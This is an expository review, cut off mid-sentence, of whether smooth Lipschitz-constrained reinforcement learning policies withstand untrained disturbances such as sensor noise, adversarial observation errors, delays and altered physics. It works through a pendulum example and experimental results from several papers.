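# Can smooth policies withstand disturbances they were never trained for?

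## What is meant by robustness, smoothness and an unseen disturbance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Today it is usually a neural network, which outputs either a single action or a probability distribution from which the agent samples one. Training adjusts the network to increase the return, the total reward of an episode. This total usually weights a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

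Agents usually train in simulation, and Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Gymnasium* that policies from idealised training environments often fail badly in the real world. Yet some policies keep working under sensor noise, attacks, altered physics or delays that they were never trained for. The usual explanation is that these policies are smooth, meaning that a small change in input causes only a small change in action. But robustness and smoothness each have more than one meaning in the literature, and whether smooth policies withstand unseen disturbances depends a good deal on which meanings are used.

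### The loop and where disturbances enter it

A rod that pivots at one end and must stand upright makes a simple example. In Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a standard test task, the policy receives three numbers: x, the cosine of the rod's angle, y, its sine, and the angular velocity ω. It outputs a torque u between −2 and 2 newton metres. With the angle θ equal to zero when the rod is upright, the reward at each step is

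$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2),$$

so the best possible reward is zero and the worst about −16.3. An episode lasts 200 steps and starts at a random angle, which means that even a good policy loses reward while it swings the rod up. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a mean return of about −149 for policies that they trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. That is a clean return: nothing disturbed the test.

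The policy and the pendulum form a feedback loop. The torque changes the pendulum's angle, the new angle produces the next observation, and the policy uses that observation to choose the next torque. An error anywhere in the loop can therefore carry over to the next step and become smaller or larger. Disturbances enter the loop at four places.

| Family | What it changes | On the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
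| Observation | The reading; the true state stays as it was | The angle sensor is off by two degrees |
| Action | The action on its way from policy to motor | The motor delivers 90% of the torque |
| Dynamics | The physics that turns state and action into the next state | Gravity is 12 instead of the default 10 |
| Timing | The moment at which a reading arrives or an action takes effect | Every torque acts two steps late |

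An observation error affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the policy's action, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, and through it the rest of the episode. It is therefore clear how smoothness helps against observation errors, since a torque that barely reacts to a false reading barely disturbs the rod. How it would help under altered gravity is not obvious, because there are no false readings whose effect it could damp.

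Researchers separate these families differently. Gu and colleagues count time delay as an observation error, and Schott and colleagues treat a changed action as a change of dynamics. Delay is worth treating separately because a late reading is a correct reading of an earlier moment, so its error depends on how the system has moved since. A reading that arrives a tenth of a second late is off by 0.1 radian, about six degrees, if the rod turns at one radian per second, but has no error if the rod is still.

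Within each family a disturbance may be random or worst-case. Gu and colleagues use Gaussian or uniform noise for the random kind. For the worst-case kind they describe a zero-sum game, in which an adversary picks, within a set limit, whatever hurts the agent most. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the aim of robust training as

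$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, U),$$

where J is the expected return, U the uncertain element (a reading, an action, the dynamics or the reward) and $\mathcal{F}$ the uncertainty set, the collection of values that the adversary may choose from. The adversary need not be a person. It can stand for the unluckiest sensor error that the specification of the sensor permits.

Robustness can be measured by how much return a policy keeps under a disturbance or by the fraction of its undisturbed return that it loses. These measures can disagree, so a claim of robustness needs both. Ahn and colleagues tested policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adding random noise to every reading of up to half that reading's normal standard deviation. The return of policies trained with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), fell by about half, from 2,658 without noise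 to 1,343. With the addition of LipsNet++, a method that limits the network's sensitivity to its input, the return fell by about a third, from 1,878 to 1,228. The LipsNet++ policies are more robust by relative loss, but their mean return was lower at every noise level in the test. The confidence intervals overlap throughout, so even the ranking by mean return is uncertain.

### Smoothness as a number

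The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a function can react. For a policy it is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

$$L = \sup_{o \neq o'} \frac{\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\|}{\|o - o'\|}.$$

This gives the global constant when taken over all pairs of inputs, and the local constant at an input when taken only over pairs in its immediate neighbourhood. For a policy that outputs a distribution, a distance between distributions replaces the difference in the numerator. Where the policy is differentiable, the local constant equals the norm of the policy Jacobian, $J(o) = \partial \pi(o) / \partial o$, the matrix of how strongly each component of the action responds to each component of the observation. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small input change.

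One policy for the pendulum, $u = -8y - 6\omega$, pushes back against the lean and the swing. Its Jacobian is (0, −8, −6), with norm $\sqrt{64 + 36} = 10$, so a sensor error of length 0.02 can change the torque by at most 0.2, a tenth of the motor's limit. The change reaches 0.2 only if the error's y and ω components are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, with no error in the other component. An error of the same length with components in the ratio 0.6 to −0.8 doesn't change the torque. Errors in random directions change it by about 0.12 (root mean square).

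The gap between random and worst-case errors is thus a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ for three inputs, and it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For a policy that acts on an 84-by-84-pixel image, with the same gradient length, the factor would be 84.

The pendulum also shows how local and global constants can differ. When the formula gives a torque above 2 newton metres, the motor is at its limit, so a small error in the reading doesn't change the torque it applies. The local constant there is zero, while the global constant is still 10.

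A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a policy good. A policy that always outputs zero torque has L = 0, and no observation error can change its actions, but it lets the rod fall.

### Smooth along the path, rough beside it

A policy is spatially smooth if small input changes in any direction change its action only slightly, which corresponds to a small Jacobian norm. It is temporally smooth if its action changes little from one time step to the next along the path the agent actually follows. A policy can be temporally smooth without being spatially smooth.

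To see how, add a term to the pendulum policy:

$$u = -8y - 6\omega + 50\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1).$$

Since x and y are the cosine and sine of one angle, $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ in every true state, and the new term vanishes. Without sensor noise, the two policies therefore produce identical torques at every step, so noise-free runs cannot reveal how sharply the new term reacts to sensor error. When the rod is upright and at rest, x = 1 and the torque is zero. If the sensor instead reads x = 0.98, the torque jumps to −1.98, nearly the motor's maximum.

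Ahn and colleagues express the same distinction through the Jacobian. If s is the true state, ε the sensor noise and a the action, then

$$\left\| \frac{da}{dt} \right\| \le \left\| J \frac{ds}{dt} \right\| + \| J \| \left\| \frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \right\|.$$

The first term of the sum depends on the Jacobian only along the direction of travel, and temporal smoothness keeps this term small. The second term depends on the full norm of the Jacobian because the noise may point in any direction.

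The best-known method that penalises both is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), from Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It is a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises or rewards some property of the policy besides return. From the ordinary objective $J_\pi$ (here a performance measure, not the Jacobian) CAPS subtracts two penalties:

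$$J^{\mathrm{CAPS}}_\pi = J_\pi - \lambda_T \,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S \,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t)\|, \qquad \bar{s}_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t, \sigma).$$

The temporal penalty compares the actions at two successive states. The spatial penalty compares the action at the current state with the action at a randomly shifted copy of that state. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the temporal and spatial penalties, respectively.

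Mysore and colleagues flew a real drone with each penalty alone and with both. They scored the motor signal by its high-frequency content, where a higher score means a rougher signal. The temporal penalty alone gave 1.10, the spatial penalty alone 0.37, and the two together 0.16. In simulation, the temporal penalty alone had scored 0.056. That policy was much less smooth in the air than in the simulation where it had trained, as one would expect if real sensors and dynamics produce inputs unlike those seen in training. The score measures the motor signal and not the policy's Jacobian, so a policy can get a low score simply because nothing disturbed it during the flight.

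The two properties are less independent than the cliff example suggests. Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal penalty also limits action differences between states that can lead to the same next state. The expected squared difference is at most twice the expected squared temporal penalty, because the penalty pulls both actions towards the action at the shared next state, and so towards each other. Nearby states often share next states, which makes some spatial smoothness likely, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Nor does the theorem cover readings that no true state produces, such as x = 0.98, y = 0.

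The experiments added noise to every reading and measured how much the action changed. Policies with only a temporal penalty did about as well as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, when the algorithm was SAC. With only a temporal penalty, a small change in a reading could in principle still cause a large change in the action, but this was mostly absent in the tasks tested.

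### How far a test lies from training

Incidental robustness is robustness to a disturbance that the training objective neither included nor was designed to counter. How surprising it is depends on how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions. For example, a pendulum policy might be trained with random errors of up to 0.02 on each reading.

- The nearest test keeps the same disturbance and makes it larger, say 0.05.
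- Further off are tests that stay within observation errors but change their character: worst-case errors instead of random ones, or a limit in another norm. The norm matters more than it may seem. A limit of 0.02 on the length of the whole error (the L2 norm) lets an adversary move the torque of the linear policy by 0.2, as above. A limit of 0.02 on each reading separately (the L∞ norm) allows 8 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.28.
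- The furthest tests come from another family altogether, such as a heavier rod or a delay.

A policy that passes the test closest to its training conditions may only have had some margin to spare. If a policy trained on sensor noise withstands a delay, that result needs an explanation.

Whether the objective included disturbances is a separate question that can't be judged from a method's name or motive. The name CAPS refers only to smoothness, but the spatial penalty contains a shifted state, and Mysore and colleagues set the size σ of the shift by the measurement noise they expect. Resistance to sensor noise of about that size is therefore hardly incidental, though resistance to a change in mass would be.

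The main regularisers have different stated purposes. CAPS is meant to stop motors from oscillating, which wastes power and wears out the hardware. On the drone, it drew 4.9 amperes, compared with 22.9 for an earlier neural controller, but its mean tracking error was 9.3 degrees per second rather than 5.2. SR²L, introduced by Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), is mainly meant to help a policy learn from less data. Its penalty also contains a worst-case shift of the observed state, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* claims resistance to measurement error as a further benefit. An entropy bonus rewards random choice of actions to encourage exploration. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits it with preventing premature convergence to poor deterministic policies, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents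 it mainly as an aid to exploration. SA-Reg, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, is explicitly meant to resist attacks, specifically worst-case errors in the observation.

Only the entropy bonus and the temporal half of CAPS leave disturbances out of the objective entirely, so any robustness they bring is fully incidental. Robustness from SR²L, SA-Reg and the spatial half of CAPS is incidental only when the test uses disturbances other than observation errors, or observation errors well beyond those in the penalty.

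### Four explanations

Four accounts of such robustness compete, and each would lead one to expect something different at the far end of the scale.

- **Smoothness protects against any small change.** A policy that reacts weakly to its input passes on little of an error, whatever the error's source, and Shen and colleagues add that environments with smooth transitions favour smooth policies in the first place.
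- **Each regulariser guards against its own hidden adversary.** Training with the regulariser is mathematically the same as training against some uncertainty set, and protection extends as far as that set does; *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) argues this for entropy and altered rewards, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends the case.
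- **Flat optima and simple behaviour are the cause.** Regularisers lead training to solutions where small changes in the network's weights cost little return, or to plainer ways of doing the task, a view related to the finding by Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, that higher entropy can smooth the optimisation landscape in some environments.
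- **The feedback loop decides.** What matters is whether policy and environment together shrink an error or amplify it from one step to the next, so that the same smooth policy may be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

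## The view that smoothness protects against any small change

Of the four explanations, this one makes the widest claim. It holds that smoothness alone covers noise, attacks, late readings and modest changes of physics, so a designer need not list the disturbances in advance. The argument has four premises:

1. The environment responds smoothly. The same action in two similar states brings similar rewards and similar next states.
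2. In such an environment some smooth policy collects nearly the best possible return, so smoothness costs little.
3. A smooth policy changes its action little under any small input error, whatever the source of the error.
4. Small changes of action cost little return.

The third premise makes the argument general, because a wrong reading has the same effect on the torque whether it comes from electrical noise, an attacker or a slow sensor. The argument needs a further step to cover altered physics, which leaves the readings correct. Stronger gravity takes the pendulum into states it rarely visited in training, and a smooth policy acts there much as it does in the nearest familiar states.

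In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) prove the second premise and, for observation errors, the fourth. They wrote about teams of cooperating agents, but the proofs don't depend on the number of agents.

### From a smooth environment to a smooth policy

Their definition of a smooth environment has two constants. For any states s and s′ and any action a,

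$$|r(s,a) - r(s',a)| \le L_r \|s-s'\|, \qquad \|P(\cdot|s,a) - P(\cdot|s',a)\|_1 \le L_P \|s-s'\|,$$

where P(·|s,a) is the distribution of the next state and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences in probability. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return after action a in state s if the agent follows π from then on. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if π picks the first action too. The two are linked by

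$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s''} P(s''|s,a)\, V^\pi(s'').$$

Take the same action in s and in s′. The immediate rewards differ by at most $L_r\|s-s'\|$. The distributions over next states differ by at most $L_P\|s-s'\|$, and no value exceeds 1/(1−γ) in size, which is the sum of 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Hence

$$|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s',a)| \le L_Q\|s-s'\|, \qquad L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

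The policy can be arbitrarily rough. After the first action, both starting points lead to almost the same mix of next states, and the policy continues the same way from each of those states regardless of the starting point.

The optimal action-value function Q* is smooth, but the optimal policy need not be. When the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, pushing left and pushing right are equally good by symmetry. Moving the rod a fraction of a degree to one side makes one push slightly better, so a tiny change in angle can flip the optimal torque from one extreme to the other.

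Near such a tie the choice hardly matters, and the proof exploits this. Replace the optimal policy by a softmax policy, which favours better actions without committing to the best one:

$$\pi_\eta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over actions gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*(s,b)} = \sum_a \pi_\eta(a|s)\,Q^*(s,a) + \frac{H}{\eta},$$

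where H is the entropy of the policy at s, at most log|A| for |A| available actions. The left side is at least the largest Q*. The softmax policy therefore gives up at most (log|A|)/η per decision. With η = (log|A|)/ε that is at most ε per decision, and at most ε/(1−γ) over a discounted episode.

The same policy is smooth. Between s and s′ each Q* value moves by at most $L_Q\|s-s'\|$, all of them together by at most |A| times that, and the softmax multiplies the change by at most η:

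$$\|\pi_\eta(\cdot|s) - \pi_\eta(\cdot|s')\|_1 \le \frac{|A|\log|A|\,L_Q}{\varepsilon}\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Bukharin and colleagues prove this result differently, by bounding the total probability of poor actions. Their proof has a small mistake, because their choice of η gives a bound of 1 when the bound must be ε. The entropy argument avoids this problem, and their theorem, which allows a loss of 2ε/(1−γ), still holds.

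The Lipschitz constant is of order $L_Q/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted loss doubles the constant. A neural network must also be able to represent such a policy. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can approximate a sufficiently smooth function while keeping almost the same Lipschitz constant. The required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is little help for images. In their traffic experiments, though, networks with 128 or 256 hidden units held up better than those with 32 or 64 when test conditions differed from training.

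### From a smooth policy to a steady return

Now let an error of size at most δ shift every observation. If the policy has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ in the L1 sense, its action distribution at any step differs from the undisturbed one by at most $L_\pi\delta$. This shifts the distribution of the next state by no more than the same amount. Later transitions can't enlarge an L1 difference between distributions, so the shifts at most add up, and after t steps the distribution of states is off by at most $tL_\pi\delta$. Summing the effect on discounted rewards gives

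$$|V^\pi(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2L_\pi\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on the wrong observations. (The factor 2 is slack: the two sums in the proof add up to half as much.)

The proof assumes nothing about the environment except that rewards are bounded. The errors may be random, worst-case or correlated over time, since the bound depends only on their size. With γ = 0.99, the bound is $20{,}000\,L_\pi\delta$, but two returns can never differ by more than 200, so the theorem is informative only when $L_\pi\delta$ is below 0.01.

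Adding the two losses gives a prediction that experiments can check. Write C for |A| log|A| L_Q. The softmax policy's return under errors of size δ falls short of the undisturbed optimum by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2C\delta}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A small ε makes the first term small and the second large, so an intermediate amount of smoothness minimises the bound. The best Lipschitz constant shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A designer who expects larger errors should therefore choose a smoother policy and accept a lower clean return.

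### Where the premises fail

The pendulum and the robots of the MuJoCo physics simulator, which Bukharin and colleagues call smooth environments, are not smooth under their own definition. The physics is deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. The probability distributions for two different next states don't overlap, so the L1 distance between them is 2 whether the states are a millimetre or a metre apart, and no finite $L_P$ satisfies the definition.

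Random noise in the dynamics makes $L_P$ finite, but $L_Q$ can still be very large. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the next state, and small differences between states neither grow nor shrink in a step, $L_P$ is about 0.8/σ. For σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, $L_Q$ is then near 8,000, although the function's whole range is 200. Another approach measures the distance between next states. If differences between states grow by at most a factor K per step, then $L_Q = L_r/(1-\gamma K)$ for the optimal action-value function, but only while γK is below 1. Near the upright position, the gap between two unforced rods grows by about a fifth every 0.05 seconds, so the pendulum fails this condition too.

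The theorem on observation errors places a similar restriction on the policy. Two slightly different torques are also at L1 distance 2, so the theorem covers only policies that randomise.

Contacts break the first premise more thoroughly. A millimetre of height can be the difference between a walking robot's foot pressing on the ground and hanging in the air, and the forces on the robot change abruptly between the two. In Lunar Lander, the reward jumps when the craft lands or crashes. Bukharin and colleagues argue that such jumps occupy a tiny fraction of the state space, so the optimal policy should still be locally smooth in most states. That is reasonable for Lunar Lander, where the craft is airborne for most of an episode, but less so for a running robot, which touches the ground at every stride.

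The second premise doesn't hold for switching tasks. In many control problems the best action is always at one limit or the other, and the difficulty is deciding when to switch. *Hamilton-Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls* (2020) describes such "bang-bang" solutions as not uncommon in optimal control. When two extremes tie, the softmax policy chooses between them at random, but a deterministic smooth policy can't. To go from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, it must pass through weak torques, which barely move a hanging rod.

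For non-smooth tasks, Bukharin and colleagues argue that the non-smooth optimum is usually fragile anyway, so a smooth policy may outperform it once something disturbs the environment. This is a fair defence of smoothness, but it means abandoning the claim that smoothness barely reduces performance. They also leave robustness to changed transition dynamics for future theoretical work, so the case for smoothness under altered physics depends on experiments.

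### Smoothness by penalty

SR²L, the method of Shen and colleagues, puts the argument into practice with a penalty that training computes afresh at the states the agent visits:

1. Pick a visited state s and add a small random shift within a set radius. The random start is necessary because the difference in action is zero, and so is its gradient, when there is no shift.
2. Adjust the shift by gradient ascent so that the policy's action at the shifted state differs as much as possible from its action at s. After each adjustment, pull the shift back inside the radius if it has left it. Shen and colleagues take ten such steps.
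3. Measure the remaining difference between the two actions. For a deterministic policy this is the squared distance, and for a random one a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.
4. Multiply the difference by a weight, add it to the training loss and update the network.

The search finds the nearby state that disrupts the action most, which is not necessarily the one that reduces the return most. Training could also lower the penalty without making the policy smoother. In the tests with the algorithm TRPO, the policy drew its actions from a normal distribution with an adjustable standard deviation σ, and the penalty was the squared distance between the two mean actions divided by σ². Training could therefore lower the penalty by raising σ, which makes the actions more random.

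Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task. On the four simulated robots they tried with TRPO, the penalty raised the mean return even without disturbance. They then tested robustness on two of the robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, by adding uniform random or worst-case errors to the observed state. Under both kinds of error, the return of the policies trained with the penalty fell more slowly as the errors grew. However, the worst-case errors came from the same ten-step search as the training penalty, so that test was close to the training conditions.

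Bukharin and colleagues tested the penalty under conditions further from those used in training. Their method, ERNIE, applies it to teams of agents and computes a gradient that accounts for how the shift depends on the network's weights. They trained four agents to control the traffic lights of a two-by-two grid of junctions, then changed the sensor noise, the speed of the cars or the road network. With COMA, an algorithm for training teams, the average rewards were as follows (closer to zero is better).

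| Test | Ordinary training | With ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | −94.0 | −78.4 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | −108.1 | −86.4 |
| Observation noise 1.0 | −113.2 | −102.5 |
| Cars at 30 m/s | −108.5 | −91.7 |

The ERNIE agents score better than the ordinary agents in every row, but they also start with higher scores. When the cars speed up, the ERNIE agents lose 13.3 points and the ordinary agents lose 14.5. Under the heavier noise, the ERNIE agents lose more, 24.1 points compared with 19.3. Their scores fall clearly less only under light noise, so most of their advantage in these tests comes from better performance without disturbances.

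Results on larger road networks depend on the algorithm. When Bukharin and colleagues copied the trained agents into a four-by-four grid, ERNIE improved the score from −402 to −217 for QCOMBO, an algorithm based on action values. For COMA the score went from −384 to −394.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty that used random Gaussian shifts in place of the worst-case search. These agents coped well with Gaussian noise but poorly with changed car speeds. A random shift mostly misses the direction in which a policy's output changes fastest, so the result would fit the view that robustness depends on worst-case sensitivity rather than on smoothness of any kind. But the shifts in the two penalties differed in size as well as direction, because the random ones had a standard deviation of 1 whatever the radius of the worst-case search, and either difference could explain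 the result.

### Smoothness by construction

A smoothness penalty constrains a policy only at the inputs where training applies it, so it may not cover readings that no true state produces, such as x = 0.98 and y = 0 for the pendulum. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) therefore uses networks that stay within a chosen Lipschitz bound at every input, whatever weights training produces.

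Such a network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through an activation function. The common activation functions never enlarge the difference between two inputs, and a matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. The product of these norms over all layers is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation, the usual method, divides each matrix by its spectral norm so that no layer enlarges the difference between two inputs, and then scales the whole network by the desired L.

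The product of the layers' norms can greatly overestimate a network's sensitivity. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two coordinates and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 1, so the bound is 1, but together they shrink every input to a tenth. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also notes that such bounds can be loose compared with a policy's true sensitivity. When the bound is loose, the network ends up much smoother than its designer asked for. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so there is no efficient way to correct this.

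The alternatives keep more of the allowance. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. AOL layers come close to orthogonal matrices by rescaling. Sandwich layers place the activation function between two matrices and constrain all three parts together:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{2}\,A^\top \Psi\, \sigma\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\right),$$

where σ is the activation function, Ψ a positive diagonal matrix, b a vector of offsets, and A and B come from one matrix with orthonormal rows. Individual weight matrices may then have norms above 1 although the layer as a whole does not stretch. Robot control had a precedent: *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) used networks whose exact constant the designer sets in advance.

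#### The pendulum

Barbara and colleagues trained ordinary and Sandwich networks to swing up a pendulum with a torque limit of 1 newton metre. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary network and reused them for the others, which if anything favours the ordinary one. The clean return was −153 for the ordinary network and −157 for a Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of L = 4. The ordinary network's policy had sharp boundaries where the torque flipped sign, and the bound visibly smoothed them.

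With a delay of two samples, or 0.1 seconds, the unconstrained policy could no longer hold the rod upright, but the policy with L = 4 still could. The same was true under worst-case observation errors of size 0.11, where the policy with L = 4 only wobbled slightly around the upright position. These attacks were stronger than those of Shen and colleagues because the attacker had access to the physics and could follow the gradient of the return itself.

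Training included neither the delay nor the attacks. Resistance to the attacks is still close to what a Lipschitz bound is for, since the bound limits the effect of any wrong reading, so the delay result is more informative. When L = 4, a late reading that is off by 0.1 can change the torque by at most 0.4, whereas the unconstrained policy may reverse it completely. This explains why the wrong reading does less harm at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that the rod stays up, which also depends on how the pendulum and policy interact.

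Over ten random initialisations per setting, policies became steadily less robust to delay and attack as L grew. At L = 3, however, performance dropped. The optimal swing-up policy is not smooth, and Barbara and colleagues suspect that no good policy satisfies so tight a limit. The sum of the two losses above predicts that an intermediate L is best.

#### Pong

In the video game Pong, the policy receives greyscale images and moves a paddle. The best possible score is 21. Barbara and colleagues trained four networks per setting and measured the smallest disturbance that made a policy lose on average. They tried uniform random noise and attacks limited in total length (ℓ2) or per pixel (ℓ∞). Disturbance sizes can be compared only within a column.

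| Network | L | Clean score | Uniform noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
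| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich policy with L = 10 loses 0.6 points of clean score, but it withstands nearly twice as much random noise as the unconstrained network, more than five times as large an ℓ∞ attack and more than ten times as large an ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 gain is expected because the bound limits ℓ2 sensitivity. The other two gains support the claim that smoothness protects against any small change, though the gain against random noise is the smallest of the three.

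With L = 5 the results are slightly worse throughout, perhaps because training had not finished. Spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy at L = 20 or below. Smoothness alone can't explain this. Barbara and colleagues estimated a lower bound on each trained network's sensitivity and found 6.05 for the spectral normalisation network at L = 20, which lost almost every point, and 6.90 for the Sandwich network at L = 10, which won almost every point. Spectral normalisation restricts the choice of smooth functions and seems to exclude the good ones.

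The same estimate was 738 for the unconstrained network, over a hundred times the figure for the best Sandwich policy, but the gain in robustness was much smaller than that. A policy that chooses among a few moves gives each a score, and an error matters only if it changes which score is highest. Halving all the scores halves the network's Lipschitz constant L, but it also halves the gaps between the scores and leaves the same one highest. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) show in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* that if a network has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1, errors smaller than half the gap between the two highest scores cannot change its decision. Their method trains the network to imitate an ordinary policy while keeping that gap wide. For discrete actions, robustness therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to L, so a small L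 alone is weak evidence that a policy is robust.

The evidence comes from only two tasks, and Barbara and colleagues call their study an initial one. Pendulum and Pong are both simulated, neither involves a robot in contact with the ground, and they tested delays only on the pendulum. The attacks on Pong were also weaker, because the game provides no gradient of the return and the attacker could only look for the largest change in the network's output.

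### From one global bound to local ones

*Robustness and Generalization in Quantum Reinforcement Learning via Lipschitz Regularization* (2024) also found the trade-off between smoothness and return in policies that run on quantum models. Stronger regularisation let them withstand larger state errors, but too much lowered the reward when noise was small. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) derives a robustness certificate for policies that imitate an expert, and cautions that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant isn't necessarily fragile.

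Much of the newer work on control no longer sets a single limit on sensitivity for all inputs. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) explains that one constant cannot suit every region of the input space, so a global constraint may rule out the best policy. A pendulum policy, for example, may need sharp reactions near the upright position and only weak ones elsewhere. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) corrected an earlier penalty on local sensitivity that had smoothed too little in practice. On a four-legged robot, their method gave smooth, energy-efficient motion that coped with sudden changes in the commanded speed. The argument from Lipschitz continuity covers small input errors, so it does not explain how the robot coped with these large, intended changes.

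Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, combine a penalty on the policy's Jacobian with a trainable filter that removes noisy frequencies from the observations. They report strong noise resistance in simulation and on real hardware, though the filter may account for some of the resistance attributed to smoothness. Where such methods reduce clean return, Ahn and colleagues attribute the loss to constraining the action in many directions at once, not to spatial smoothness itself.

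Humanoid robots would be a harder test than the pendulum, but robustness has not been the main goal of research on them. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid studies used Lipschitz constraints mainly to reduce oscillation and usually set the same limit in every direction. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses the same method that did so badly in Pong.

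For altered physics, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) supplies part of the missing theory. It treats the difference between the real machine and its model as a disturbance d that depends on the state x. If the model is exact at the target state x = 0, then

$$\|d(x)\| \le (K_x + K_u L)\,\|x\|,$$

where $K_x$ and $K_u$ limit how fast the model's error grows with the state and with the action, and L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. A smoother policy reduces the second term and leaves the first untouched. If the model has gravity wrong, the error enters through the state, and no amount of smoothness makes it smaller. L must also stay large enough for the policy to control the machine at all.

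## The view that each regulariser guards against its own hidden adversary

The theory behind the smoothness account does not cover altered physics. The hidden-adversary account is narrower but more exact, because it ties each regulariser to a definite uncertainty set, even though the training includes no adversary.

Let J(π) be the policy's expected return, Ω(π) the penalty and $\mathcal{F}$ the uncertainty set. The claim is that

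$$J(\pi) - \Omega(\pi) \ \le\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, U),$$

with equality in the best cases. Training maximises the left side, and whatever value it reaches there, the policy's return is at least as high for every U in $\mathcal{F}$. Nothing follows for a disturbance outside $\mathcal{F}$, so everything depends on what the set contains. For entropy, the regulariser that theorists have studied most, a few lines of algebra give the answer.

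### Entropy and the simplest adversary

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, of which SAC is an example, adds αH(π) to the reward at every step. The entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly, and the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. Take a single decision with α = 1, and let q be any probability distribution over the actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log q(a)] = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

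The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q = π. The smallest value of the left side over all q is therefore H(π), which gives

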